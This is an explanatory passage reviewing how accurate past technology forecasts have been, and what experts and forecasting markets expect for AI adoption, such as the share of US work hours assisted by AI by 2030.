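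A third figure should in principle determine the ceiling. ChatGPT had 0.5 billion weekly users at the end of March 2025, and the logistic curve through all three points has a ceiling of only 1.35 billion, which would mean ChatGPT had reached 89% of its ceiling by September 2026. If the March figure had been 0.6 billion, the ceiling would have been 1.9 billion. The September count may also include OpenAI's other products, so none of these ceilings is reliable.

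The basic Bass model also assumes that nobody who adopts a product ever gives it up, but ChatGPT's weekly users can leave for Gemini or lose interest. Some extensions of the model allow for people leaving, though the forecaster must then estimate another number from the same few figures.

### How often have technology forecasts come true?

Researchers have to decide how close a forecast must be to count as correct. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the date it predicted. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

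*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14% of longer ones. The study covered 310 forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, while forecasts made with quantitative methods were the most accurate about when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

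Mullins, one of the study's co-authors, repeated the work in 2012 with a larger sample. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. But no combination of the recorded attributes could predict which forecasts would succeed.

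The 2018 study used the same 30% rule for forecasts of ten years or more, and covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. These are the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
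| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

This is weaker evidence against asking experts than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND exercise in 1964. All the forecasts based on judging a trend without numbers came from one NASA report. Among the documents that extended numerical trends, success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for another NASA report. The results may therefore reflect the particular documents and subjects as much as the methods.

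Unlike the earlier studies, this one found no decline in accuracy as the forecast period lengthened. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule may partly explain this, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a 30-year one. Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned the study, also chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour.

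Mullins compared these rates with a random guess, which would succeed an estimated 21% of the time, and concluded that every method did better. However, expert opinion scored below 21%, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. Trends, models and scenarios did beat 21%, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, finds the random baseline unconvincing. Comparing each forecast with a simple extension of the trend at the time would be a harder test.

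The study also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only events that eventually happened. A forecast of an event for 1990 has no measurable error if the event still hasn't happened, so the comparison excludes the most overoptimistic forecasts.

### Ready by a date, or in wide use by that date?

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy than the 14% for long forecasts. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for around 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies.

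But their scoring was more generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. A forecast could still count if the technology arrived 15 years early, but it would have been wrong under the 30% rule. The scientists could also give partial credit. None of this required wide use, so 0.76 measures how well people predicted what engineers would be able to build, which is easier than predicting when most people will use it.

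Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did better because steady trends in the power and cost of computers were already visible in 1967. AI has similar trends today, which is a reason for some optimism about forecasting its price and performance.

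The closest match to forecasts of mass use comes from the TechCast project, which predicted the year when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its ten-year forecasts were typically off by only one to three years. However, experts apparently judged when each technology had reached 30%, and they may not have had good usage data.

Companies often use Gartner's hype cycle, a yearly chart that places technologies on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to steady use and gives a rough number of years until each reaches mainstream adoption. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts since 2000 and found that many technologies had appeared only once and just a handful had followed the whole curve. His review was informal and didn't score the forecasts' accuracy, but it suggests that a technology's place on the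 chart is weak evidence of when it will be widely used.

### Forecasts of AI that have come due

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though Prieto found this could be due to chance.

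A 2022 tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have since come due. Experts gave only a 21% chance that language models would reach the score they later achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 9%.

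The same institute now surveys a panel of 339 experts on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The panel therefore seems to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

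Correcting adoption forecasts by the same amount would be a mistake, because better models don't automatically bring more use and the Metaculus forecasters erred in different directions on different kinds of question. The adoption forecasts with the best record so far look only six months ahead. In Census surveys, American firms' plans to use AI have twice come close to the actual rate.

### What experts expect by 2030

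The panel's median forecasts for the United States in 2030 are that autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, that 15% of adults will use AI for companionship at least once a day (up from 6%), and that generative AI will assist 18% of work hours. The public's median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI was 10%.

Experts were far from certain about these numbers and disagreed with each other, which the 18% figure alone doesn't show. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AI would assist less than 9% of work hours. Across all questions that allowed a range of answers, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

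The forecast for work hours is the easiest to check so far. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lists the panel's forecasts for earlier years as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The survey behind the question put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so it was probably between 5% and 6% for much of 2025, a little above the panel's 4%.

That error was small because two larger ones mostly cancelled out. The panel had seen a starting figure of 2%, which was too low. It came from an early version of the survey's results, which the researchers later revised upwards. The panel also expected growth to be too fast. Its forecast of 4% meant that AI's share of work hours would double in about a year, but in the revised figures the share rose by only about 40%.

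We can compare the remaining forecasts with two simple extensions of the trend from November 2024 to May 2026:

| End of year | Same number of points added each year | Same percentage growth each year | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 8% |
| 2030 | 13% | 23% | 18% |

The experts' figure for 2030 is almost exactly halfway between the two trend lines. The median on Manifold's play-money market is slightly higher, between 20% and 25%, with about a 15% chance of less than 10% of work hours. Both trend lines start from the revised estimate for late 2024, which was the midpoint of a wide range.

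Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) say in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that they now repeat the survey every quarter and publish the adoption rates in a public tracker. If growth continues at roughly its recent pace, AI's share of work hours will pass the panel's 8% during 2027, which will give forecasters a reason to raise their estimates for 2030.
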